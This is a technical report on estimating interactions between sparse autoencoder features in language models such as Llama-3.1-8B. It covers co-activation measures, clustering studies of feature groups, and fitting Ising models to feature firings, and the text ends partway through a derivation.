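# Estimating the interactions between sparse autoencoder features

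## What sparse autoencoder features are and how they can interact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. Single entries rarely mean anything to people, so an SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes the well-known example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening that direction makes the model more likely to write about the bridge.

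Researchers usually interpret sparse autoencoder features one at a time. This does not show which features activate together, which exclude one another, and which jointly represent a concept that no single feature represents.

### The autoencoder and its variants

For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes a code $z$ and from it a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

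The matrix $W$ and the offset $b_e$ give every feature a score on this token, its pre-activation. The function $g$ then sets most scores to zero and lets none be negative. What remains, $z_i$, is the activation of feature $i$. The vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. Training minimises

$$\sum_x \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

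where the first term is the reconstruction error, $R$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several such SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. One of the SAEs has 32,768 features, eight times the width of the activation vector, and about 64 of them fire on a typical token. It accounts for 85.8% of the variance in activations it was not trained on, so any analysis of its features misses about a seventh of the variance.

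SAE designs differ mainly in how $g$ determines which features fire. In an L1 SAE, a feature fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and a penalty on the sum of activations keeps most features inactive. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, and the feature fires only when its pre-activation exceeds that threshold. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest. During training, BatchTopK ranks pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ becomes the average number of features per token and some tokens use more than others.

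*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each rule for determining which features fire carries an assumption about how concepts lie in activation space. An L1 or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. Whether a TopK feature fires depends on other features' scores as well as its own, which suits concepts separated by angle, provided they all need the same number of dimensions. Because TopK fixes the number of features that fire, each one that fires takes another's place, so some negative dependence between features comes from the selection rule rather than from the language or the model.

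### From directions to manifolds

SAEs grew out of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum of a few directions, and each weight measures how strongly that direction's concept is present. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. A causal version concerns whether the same vector both measures a concept and changes it. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week represented on a circle and numbers represented on a spiral. The weak version allows for these exceptions, but this makes it very hard to refute.

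They also warn that a claim about representation, whether it involves curved or straight shapes, only makes sense for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. In their example, a network trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts reached 99% accuracy at telling "my piece" from "your piece" but only 62–75% at telling black from white, which on its own looks like evidence for something nonlinear.

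The generalisation lets a concept have a value as well as a strength. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give each feature a small subspace, inside which its direction moves as the value changes. Bhalla and colleagues call their form of the idea an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

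Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold, here a smooth low-dimensional curve or surface, for one concept. $S$ is the small set of concepts present on this token, $m_i$ is the point on the manifold that gives the concept's current value, and $f_i$ maps that point into activation space. At the end of a sentence about a warm Tuesday, the activation might be the sum of a point on a temperature curve, a point on a weekday ring, and other terms. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer the formula as a setting for proofs and do not claim that real networks follow it. They also concede that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it fits.

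A manifold has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle $\theta$ fixes a point on it, but its points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ span a plane, so its embedding dimension is 2. Bhalla and colleagues take the embedding dimension as the number of features required to span a manifold, which is two for the circle. However, SAE codes cannot be negative, and two directions with non-negative weights reach only the wedge between them. A circle centred on the origin therefore needs at least three features, unless an offset shifts it into the wedge.

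Curves in real models also tend to occupy more dimensions than their idealized shapes require. In Mistral 7B, another language model, Modell and colleagues found that the rings for days and months extend into a third dimension that earlier flat plots did not show. They suggest this happens because later layers read activations largely through linear operations, and a linear readout can compute more functions of the value when the curve bends through more dimensions.

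### Evidence that the curves exist and matter

The basic evidence comes from projections of the model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentence templates, filled one slot with each value of a concept in turn, and recorded the layer-19 activation at the last token. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these activations varied most.

| Concept | Prompts | Template | Reported shape |
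|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 420 | "It's [time] on [day]" | circle |
| Years | 199 | "The date is [year]" | helix |
| Colours | about 900 | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | paraboloid |
| Temperature | 150 | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | line |

("Line" here means an open curve with two ends, which may bend.) In each plot, nearby points have similar meanings. The ordering can be very exact. For twentieth-century years in the much smaller GPT-2, Modell and colleagues measured a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position along the curve. But a template that changes in only one slot almost guarantees that the main components will follow that slot. The plots show how the values are arranged, but not whether the model uses the arrangement.

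Bhalla and colleagues ran a steering test, which changes an activation while the model is running and measures the effect on its output. They kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance, divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins and calculated the average activation, or centroid, of each bin. They then placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between neighbouring centroids. Starting from a prompt near the middle of the range, they added the shift towards each point in turn to the layer-19 activation and recorded the probabilities of a few words that indicate the concept's value. For temperature, the prompt continued with ", which is" and the words ranged from "freezing" to "burning". For days, the words were the names of the seven days. The probabilities changed smoothly and in order. But the procedure, as described, doesn't test another path for comparison, so it can't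 by itself show that the curve matters more than the values at its centroids.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering in a straight line, again in Llama 3.1 8B but at layer 28. The team overlaps heavily with Bhalla's. Their prompts were small sums such as "What is four days after Monday?". For every pair of answers, they moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, either straight or along a smooth curve fitted through all the centroids. Probability passed through the intermediate days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. They scored each path by how far the model's outputs strayed from those it produces without steering, so lower scores are better. Weekdays scored 0.34 along the curve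 and 0.93 along the line, months 0.36 and 1.09, and ages 5.21 and 13.49. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure of straight-line steering, in which the model's predictions about a number spread out too widely along the way.

Part of the curve's advantage over the straight line is built in, because only the curve passes through the centroids of the days in between. Papers disagree about whether the representation is continuous between neighbouring centroids. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which used SAEs to find the weekday and month circles, reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to do calendar arithmetic and that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the continuity. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday ring at layer 2, the output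 barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The response was smoother only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output.

They also checked whether the model represents anything between neighbouring days on the ring. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of equal size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Once they subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike, the activations from 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text formed seven clusters.

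Gupta and colleagues do not call the ring spurious. They acknowledge that weekdays, as a discrete concept, may be the case most likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces. Even so, their result changes how one should interpret an SAE. If the model represents weekdays as seven separate states, then an SAE with one feature per weekday describes it well and has not split a continuous curve into pieces. The continuous interpretation is still plausible for years, temperatures and colours, though nobody has yet run the same tests on those curves.

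### Three meanings of interaction

"Interaction" can mean three different things for a pair of SAE features, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ of two features may overlap. If the dot product $d_i \cdot d_j$ is far from zero, the vectors that the two features add partly reinforce or cancel each other. This overlap depends only on the SAE's weights, so one can compute it without running the model on any text.

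The activations of two sparse autoencoder features may be statistically dependent, so that knowing whether feature $i$ is active on a token changes the probability that feature $j$ is. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two sources of this dependence. Structural co-activation occurs when two features represent parts of the same manifold. Correlational co-occurrence occurs when two separate concepts tend to appear in the same texts, as hospitals and nurses do. A raw count of joint firings mixes the two and favours features that fire on nearly every token. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates the direct dependence between two features given all the others.

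Or the two may have a joint effect on later computation. Let $F$ be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of a word, and let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors that the features add. The joint effect is

$$F(x+a+b) - F(x+a) - F(x+b) + F(x),$$

which is zero when the two contributions simply add up. Measuring it takes an intervention on the running model.

Features can be related in one of these ways without being related in the others. Two features that span a plane can be perpendicular and still fire together on every relevant token. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature labelled as cold weather firing at one end of the temperature curve and a feature labelled as extreme heat firing at the other. These two probably fire together very rarely, though both belong to the same concept. Relations between features have to be measured because labels can miss them.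 Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* displays a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", together with the 23 SAE features that reconstruct it. The features' automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption and names containing "tor", but none mentions rhyme. A group of features can also contain members that don't belong. A few of these 23, such as the one for boundaries between XML tags, look like strays.

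In the rest of this report, "interaction" means dependence between the firings of features. We use the overlap between the features' directions and their joint effect on the model's output as checks on that dependence.

To estimate interactions, researchers first run the SAE over a large body of text and record which features fire on which tokens. With 64 of 32,768 features active at a time, an average feature fires on one token in 512, and two unrelated features that each fire at that rate coincide on about one token in 262,000. A million tokens would give only about four chance coincidences for such a pair, and there are some 537 million pairs. Researchers then choose a measure of dependence, from simple co-activation rates to Ising couplings, and fit it to the recorded data. They use a clustering method to propose groups of features from the resulting table of pairwise strengths. They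 must then check each group by examining the geometry of its decoder directions, testing it on text not used in the fit, and observing what the model does when they intervene along the shape the group is supposed to encode.

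## Choosing a simple measure of association between two features

Most estimates of the association between two features, $i$ and $j$, begin with four counts over the $N$ tokens on which the SAE is run. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both features fire, $n_{10}$ the number on which only $i$ fires, $n_{01}$ the number on which only $j$ fires, and $n_{00}$ the number on which neither fires. Feature $i$ fires on $n_i = n_{11} + n_{10}$ tokens, at a rate of $p_i = n_i/N$, and $p_j$ is defined in the same way. The joint rate is $p_{ij} = n_{11}/N$. If the two features were independent, $p_{ij}$ would equal $p_i p_j$. SAE features fire so rarely that the measured association can depend heavily on how one compares $p_{ij}$ with $p_i p_j$.

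### Five measures

Decoder cosine similarity does not use the counts at all. It compares the two decoder directions:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It can be computed exactly even for the rarest features. But it can miss a group of features when they are perpendicular, like the two in the earlier example that span a plane. Bhalla and colleagues point out that features covering separate patches of a manifold need not point in similar directions either.

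Conditional co-activation probability is the share of feature $i$'s firings on which $j$ also fires:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_i}.$$

Conditional probability depends on the order of the pair. If a "Tuesday" feature fires only where a general "weekday" feature fires, the probability of "weekday" given "Tuesday" is 1, while the reverse is around one in seven. This asymmetry helps to find features nested inside others. However, the measure doesn't correct for chance, so a feature that fires on half of all tokens has a probability of about 0.5 given any unrelated feature. Jaccard similarity is symmetric. It divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one fires, $n_{11}/(n_i + n_j - n_{11})$, which keeps very common features from scoring highly with rare ones. But it can't fall below zero, and unrelated rare features already score close to zero,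 so it barely distinguishes features that avoid each other from features that are independent.

Pearson correlation does have a zero point at independence. For on/off data it is called the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}.$$

Another option is to correlate the activation magnitudes, as Bhalla and colleagues did when they compared measures on known manifolds, but the tokens with the strongest activations then mostly determine the result. Phi's range depends on the firing rates, which is a less obvious defect. If two features both fire at rate $p$ and never fire together, phi takes its lowest possible value, $-p/(1-p)$. At a rate of one token in 512, that minimum is about −0.002.

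Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed joint rate and the rate expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}.$$

PMI has the same size but opposite sign for features that fire together twenty times more often and twenty times less often than they would if they were independent. But PMI tends to be higher for rare features. Two features that each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, score 13.8 from a single co-occurrence. Two features that each fire on half of all tokens, and fire together on 49% of all tokens, score only 0.67.

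The log odds ratio compares the odds that $j$ fires when $i$ is active with the odds when $i$ is inactive:

$$\ln \mathrm{OR} = \ln \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

The nearly inseparable pair that scored 0.67 on PMI has a log odds ratio of 7.8. Multiplying both counts for tokens where $i$ is active by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a feature doesn't score higher or lower merely for being common. The log odds ratio is also the closest of these measures to the Ising model. In an Ising model of two features, each taking the value +1 or −1, the coupling $J$ is a quarter of the log odds ratio.

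If any of the four counts is zero, the log odds ratio is infinite or undefined, so analysts usually add a small constant, often 0.5, to every count.

### A worked example with two rare features

Suppose two features each fire on 10,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. If they fired independently, we would expect them to fire together on 100 tokens. The table compares that baseline with a pair that fires together on 2,000 tokens and a pair that fires together on only 5.

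| Measure | 2,000 joint firings | 100 (chance) | 5 joint firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Phi | +0.19 | 0 | −0.01 |
| PMI | +3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Quarter of the log odds ratio | +0.86 | 0 | −0.75 |

The first pair fires together twenty times more often than chance and the second twenty times less often. PMI and the log odds ratio have similar magnitudes for the two pairs, but phi is 0.19 for the first and about −0.01 for the second. The second value is nearly the lowest possible, since two features with these firing rates have a phi of −0.0101 if they never fire together.

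Phi still detects the exclusion statistically. If the features were independent of each other and the tokens were too, phi would have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N} = 0.001$, so the observed value lies almost ten standard errors below zero. But phi's small size becomes a problem when a clustering algorithm uses it as the strength of a link. Keeping only pairs with $|\phi|$ above 0.05 would discard every mutually exclusive pair of features this rare. These pairs matter because mutual exclusion is the main sign of what Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, where each feature covers its own patch of a manifold.

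Exclusion also takes more text to establish than attraction. The usual standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, so the smallest count contributes most to it. A quarter of the log odds ratio is 0.86 ± 0.007 for the first pair and −0.75 ± 0.11 for the second, but the real errors will be larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If two features never fire together, the value depends on the constant the analyst adds to each count. A constant of 0.5 gives −1.33, and 0.1 gives −1.73.

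A million tokens is far too few for typical features in the 32,768-feature SAE described earlier. An average pair of independent features would fire together only about four times, and roughly 2% of independent pairs would never do so, so about 12 million pairs would look mutually exclusive by accident. About 26 million tokens are needed for an average pair to be expected to fire together 100 times, as in the example.

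### Clustering features by decoder direction

Researchers had used several of these measures to group features before anyone fitted an Ising model to them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used decoder cosine similarity in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Two features and an offset can reconstruct a circle, but both features must then be active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expected a large SAE to learn many features spread around the circle, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours.

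Cosine similarity can find a circle even though features on opposite sides point in opposite directions, because a clustering method that follows links from neighbour to neighbour will go all the way round. Seven evenly spaced directions on a flat circle have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours, which is enough to link them at a threshold of 0.5. With five directions, the cosine drops to 0.31 and neighbours are no longer linked. The team tested the idea by training a 64-feature SAE on artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, and the two resulting clusters matched the planes exactly.

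They then applied the method to two language models. For GPT-2 Small, they took an existing SAE with about 25,000 features at layer 7 and used spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of tightly linked parts. They chose 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 features and clustered the one at layer 8. Spectral clustering was difficult at that size, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters this produced.

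They ran activations through the SAE, switched off every feature outside a cluster and applied principal component analysis to the partial reconstructions to see what the cluster represented. They found circles for days, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active. Switching off the other features probably helped, since raw activations are much noisier. In Gupta and colleagues' web text, activations for a single weekday typically scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while adjacent weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart.

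Engels and colleagues tried to automate the search with two scores. The first measures how much two coordinates of the reconstruction depend on each other after a rotation that makes them as independent as possible. The second measures how many points fall within a narrow band, as they would if the cluster mixed separate one-dimensional features. When they combined the scores, the GPT-2 clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Combining the scores differently moved months to 105th, so the ranking helps narrow the search but isn't enough to complete it.

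They also used the weekday cluster to intervene in Mistral. They changed the day within the plane found from the cluster and measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer to the new one. A more negative score means a stronger effect. At layer 8, this plane scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both layer-8 fits at layer 6, the plane still scored −2.32, while the circle scored 0.03.

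The researchers found few such shapes among so many clusters. They could not tell whether language models contain few of them, whether their clustering missed them or whether they had failed to recognise them. The Mistral weekday cluster also depended on the cosine threshold. Nearly all features merged into one cluster when the threshold was too low, and every feature stood alone when it was too high. The researchers suggested linking features by the larger of their cosine and Jaccard similarities, which would add evidence about when features fire.

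### Clustering features by co-occurrence

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped features by co-occurrence alone, then tested whether the features in each group also lay close together in decoder space. They used Google's Gemma-2-2b and a layer 12 SAE with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 fire on each token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

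From these counts they computed phi, Jaccard similarity and three other measures, and applied spectral clustering to each. One of the others, the simple matching coefficient, is the share of blocks on which two features are both on or both off. It works poorly for rare features when counting by token, because nearly all the agreement comes from tokens on which neither feature fires. In the worked example it would be 0.984 for the attracted pair and 0.980 for both the independent and exclusive pairs.

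With two clusters, phi separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three, the English features split mainly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures.

They compared the lobes with decoder geometry in two ways. They measured how well the lobes agreed with a separate clustering by decoder cosine, and they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Phi gave the best match on both tests, with results 954 and 74 standard deviations from what shuffled labels and random directions would produce. These figures rule out coincidence but don't measure how close the match is, because with thousands of features even a modest correspondence lies far outside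 the range of chance.

Counting by block also changes what the association means. A feature that fires on one token in 400, the average for this SAE, would appear in almost half of all blocks if its firings were scattered at random. Real firings are more clustered, and the activation threshold removes some, but features are still much more common by block than by token, so phi can fall further below zero. But counting by block can hide exclusion. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may never fire on the same token, but a text that mentions one day often mentions the other, so their association could be strongly negative by token and positive by block. Block counts are therefore suitable for finding topics, but finding features that divide up a manifold requires token counts.

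Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted feature co-occurrences by token. They studied seven SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 49,152 features, and other SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. For GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. They then linked features by Jaccard similarity, raising the threshold for a link until the largest connected cluster had at most 200 features.

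In Gemma, many features fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text. This created so many strong links that the search settled on a very high threshold. Excluding special tokens from the counts solved the problem, and it is worth checking for the same problem when computing co-activation rates.

Observed co-occurrence varied much more widely than the product $p_i p_j$ predicts. Many pairs fired together less often than chance predicts, and a smaller number did so more often. As the SAEs became wider, co-occurrence fell and clusters became smaller and fewer. The researchers take this as a sign that finer-grained features are more independent. For example, a small SAE might have to combine a "red" feature with a "circle" feature, while a larger one has a single feature for red circles.

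The procedure probably contributes to this trend. The limit of 200 features is about a quarter of the narrowest SAE but only 0.4% of the widest, and each SAE gets its own threshold, so a change in cluster size may reflect the threshold as well as the features. In GPT-2, the number of active features also levelled off at around 30 per token as the SAEs widened, so the average feature fired less often and chance coincidences became less common.

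Co-occurrence can reveal a feature's role, but it can miss related features that rarely fire together. At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, one cluster contained a feature for each weekday and an eighth feature linked to all of them. The eighth looks like another "Tuesday" feature when examined alone, but in combination with the others it marks weekday tokens that lack a leading space. The seven day features fire on different days and are in the same cluster only because of their links to the eighth. Without it, Jaccard similarity would probably have left them isolated. A similar cluster for the months omitted the feature for May because it had no strong links to any other feature.

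At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of features for number words from "two" to "ten" that was also missing a member. They trained a linear detector for number words to look for others. The feature for "one" aligned more closely with the detector than features in the cluster did, but it rarely fired with any of them. A measure that also used decoder directions might have included it.

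In other cases, the strengths of co-active features carried information that on/off counts discard. At layer 12 of Gemma, features for "some of" and "all of" were both active on intermediate phrases. The "some of" feature was stronger on "many of", and the "all of" feature was stronger on "almost all of". Other features seemed to fire together because the text was ambiguous. In GPT-2, phrases such as "how I train you", which could begin a question or be part of a statement, activated features for both uses of "how".

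### Comparing the contexts in which features fire

Two features can also resemble each other because they fire in similar contexts, even if they never fire on the same token. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tested one way to measure this. They chose 2,048 of the 24,576 features in an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and ran the SAE on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, emails and several languages. For each chosen feature, they drew a graph of the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations and linked tokens that appeared together at least three times.

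They compared the graphs with a graph kernel, a function that scores how similar two graphs are in structure. Their kernel labels each token by how often it co-occurs with the others, repeatedly averages each label with those of its neighbours, and compares the resulting distributions of labels. They then divided the features into ten clusters. To evaluate the clusters, they categorised each feature by the kind of characters in its typical tokens, such as letters or symbols, and measured purity, the share of features that belong to the most common category in their cluster.

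| Method | Overall purity | Purity of clusters dominated by letters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph kernel | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token frequencies | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The zero for decoder cosine means that none of its clusters consisted mainly of letter features. If symbol features dominated all ten, its overall purity of 0.754 is the proportion of symbol features in the sample, and putting every feature into one cluster would score the same. The graph kernel's 0.760 is barely better. Plain token frequencies scored higher than both, though they had an advantage because the labels come from the same lists of frequent tokens.

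Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token frequencies. Removing the graphs' links reduced the purity of letter clusters to zero, so the links carry information. But a simpler comparison of the same co-occurrence counts, without the kernel, reached 0.729 on letter clusters, while the kernel averaged 0.500 over ten runs. Similar contexts could still help group mutually exclusive features, such as those for different weekdays, but this experiment doesn't test that because its labels distinguish only broad types of character.

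### When a third feature explains the association

All of these measures use only two features at a time, so they can't distinguish a direct dependence from one that a third feature produces. The attracted pair in the worked example could have no direct dependence. Suppose a third feature marks a topic, such as medicine, and is active on 50,000 of the million tokens. Within that topic, the first two features each fire on one token in five, independently of each other, and outside it they never fire. Each then fires 10,000 times, and they fire together on one in 25 of the topic's tokens, or 2,000 times. Every value in the first column of the table stays the same, but among the medical tokens alone, phi and the log odds ratio are both zero.

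The exclusive pair could arise in a similar way. If each feature belongs to a different topic of 50,000 tokens, and the two topics share only 125 tokens, we would expect five joint firings by chance. Decoder cosine has a geometric version of the same problem. If two otherwise perpendicular directions each contain an equal share of a third direction, their cosine can be 0.5, the threshold that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral.

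An analyst can easily check a suspected third feature by splitting the tokens according to whether it is active and recalculating the association in each part. But every pair in a 32,768-feature SAE has 32,766 possible third features, and several may act together. Splitting on several at once would soon leave parts too small for reliable counts. An Ising model avoids this splitting by estimating all the pairwise dependencies together.

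## Fitting an Ising model to feature firings

Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. In the version for SAEs, each feature plays the part of an atom and is either on or off for a given token. Write $s_i = +1$ if feature $i$ fires on the token and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't. For $c$ features, the probability of a complete on/off pattern $s = (s_1, \dots, s_c)$ is

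$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ favours patterns in which features $i$ and $j$ are both on or both off, while a negative one favours patterns in which only one of them is on. The field $h_i$ pushes feature $i$ towards on or off regardless of the other features. Dividing by the normalising constant $Z$, which is the sum of the exponential over all $2^c$ patterns, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

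### What couplings and fields measure

Suppose we hold every feature except $i$ and $j$ fixed. The probabilities of the four remaining combinations are then proportional to

$$\exp(J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + a_i s_i + a_j s_j),$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ collect the two fields and the influence of the other features. The log odds ratio of these four probabilities is $4J_{ij}$. The coupling is therefore still a quarter of the log odds ratio, as in the two-feature model, but now among tokens that share the same pattern for all the other features. The model assumes that this ratio is the same for every such pattern. If two features attract each other in medical text and avoid each other elsewhere, one coupling can't describe both relationships.

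When $J_{ij}$ is zero, the expression splits into a factor for $i$ and a factor for $j$, so the two features are independent given all the others. This is the Markov property of the Ising model. Bhalla and colleagues rely on the fact that, provided every pattern has positive probability, a coupling is zero if and only if the two features are conditionally independent.

The condition that every pattern can occur matters because conditional independence is otherwise ambiguous. Suppose feature A fires exactly when feature B doesn't. Once we know either one, the other adds no information about a third feature C, so neither seems to need a link to C, even if C depends on the pair. A TopK SAE also breaks the condition, since it allows only patterns with exactly $k$ active features.

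Fields are harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues expect them to account for firing rates, so that a feature active almost everywhere has a large field and weak couplings. But in the +1/−1 coding, silent features also contribute to the sum over couplings. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 512 when all the others are silent, and has couplings of 0.5 with twenty of them. Its field is then +6.9, which looks like the field of a feature that is nearly always on. If we code the features as 1 and 0 instead, the field is the log odds of firing when all the others are silent, here −6.2. Switching to this coding multiplies every coupling by four, and couplings of zero stay zero. Bhalla and colleagues use both codings in their paper, so comparing coupling strengths requires checking which one applies.

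### Why the model has this form

Many distributions have the same firing rates and pairwise co-activation rates. The Ising model is the one with the greatest entropy, $S = -\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s)$, a measure of how unpredictable the pattern is. To derive it, we maximise $S$ while fixing the averages $\langle s_i\rangle = 2p_i - 1$ and $\langle s_i s_j\rangle = 1 - 2p_i - 2p_j + 4p_{ij}$, where $p_i$ and $p_{ij}$ are the firing rates and joint rates defined earlier. With a multiplier for each constraint, the condition for a maximum is

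$$-\ln p(s) - 1 + \alpha + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j = 0.$$

Solving for $p(s)$ gives the Ising model. The fields are the multipliers for the firing rates, the couplings are the multipliers for the joint rates, and $\alpha$ sets the normalising constant.

No other distribution with the same averages does better. Let $q$ be such a distribution. Since $\ln p(s)$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $s_i$ and $s_i s_j$, its average is the same under $q$ as under $p$. It follows that

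$$S(p) - S(q) = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)} \ge 0,$$

with equality only if $q = p$.

When only firing rates and pairwise co-activations are known, the maximum entropy principle justifies using a model with no further structure, but the firings themselves may still have more. For example, three features could have a joint dependence that can't be detected from pairwise co-activations, and finding it would require comparing the model with new data.

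### A chain of three features

Two features can be correlated even when the coupling between them is zero. Suppose three features, A, B and C, have zero fields, couplings of 1 between A and B and between B and C, and no coupling between A and C. Each then fires on half of all tokens. Real SAE features fire far less often, but this rate keeps the arithmetic simple. The correlation between A and B is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, and so is the correlation between B and C. The correlation between A and C is the product of the two, 0.58.

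A rule that linked features with correlations above 0.5 would connect all three. The log odds ratio wouldn't help either, since a quarter of its value for A and C is 0.66. But the dependence disappears once we look only at tokens on which B fires. Out of a million tokens, about 500,000 meet that condition:

| | C on | C off |
|---|---|---|
| **A on** | 387,902 | 52,497 |
| **A off** | 52,497 | 7,105 |

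The odds that C fires are about 7.4 to 1 when B is active and about 1 to 7.4 when B is silent, whether or not A is active. A correct fit therefore gives a coupling of zero between A and C.

For jointly Gaussian data, the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) separates direct from indirect dependence in the same way. A zero entry means that two variables are independent given the rest. Bhalla and colleagues argue against using it on SAE codes because the codes are far from Gaussian. Most activations are exactly zero, none is negative, and a selection rule such as TopK restricts which ones can be positive together.

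In the chain, the precision matrix happens to give the right zero even for on/off data, because B has only two states and a straight line can pass exactly through the average value of A in each. With several linked neighbours and nonzero fields, the averages for the different combinations of neighbour states generally don't lie on a flat surface, so entries that should be zero may not be. The Ising model is made for binary data, but it discards firing strength, so a token on which a feature barely fires counts the same as one on which it fires at full strength.

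### One logistic regression per feature

The standard way to fit the model would be to choose the fields and couplings that give the data the highest likelihood. Bae, Bocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition*, derive the adjustment this requires. One raises each coupling in proportion to the gap

$$\langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{model}}$$

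and adjusts each field by the corresponding gap in $\langle s_i\rangle$. The fit is complete when all the gaps close. But calculating the model's averages exactly requires a sum over every pattern at every step. Twenty features have about a million patterns, which is manageable. The 512 features of the SAEs in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic tests have about $10^{154}$.

Pseudo-likelihood avoids the sum by predicting one feature at a time. When all the other features are fixed, only two patterns remain possible, and $Z$ cancels from their ratio:

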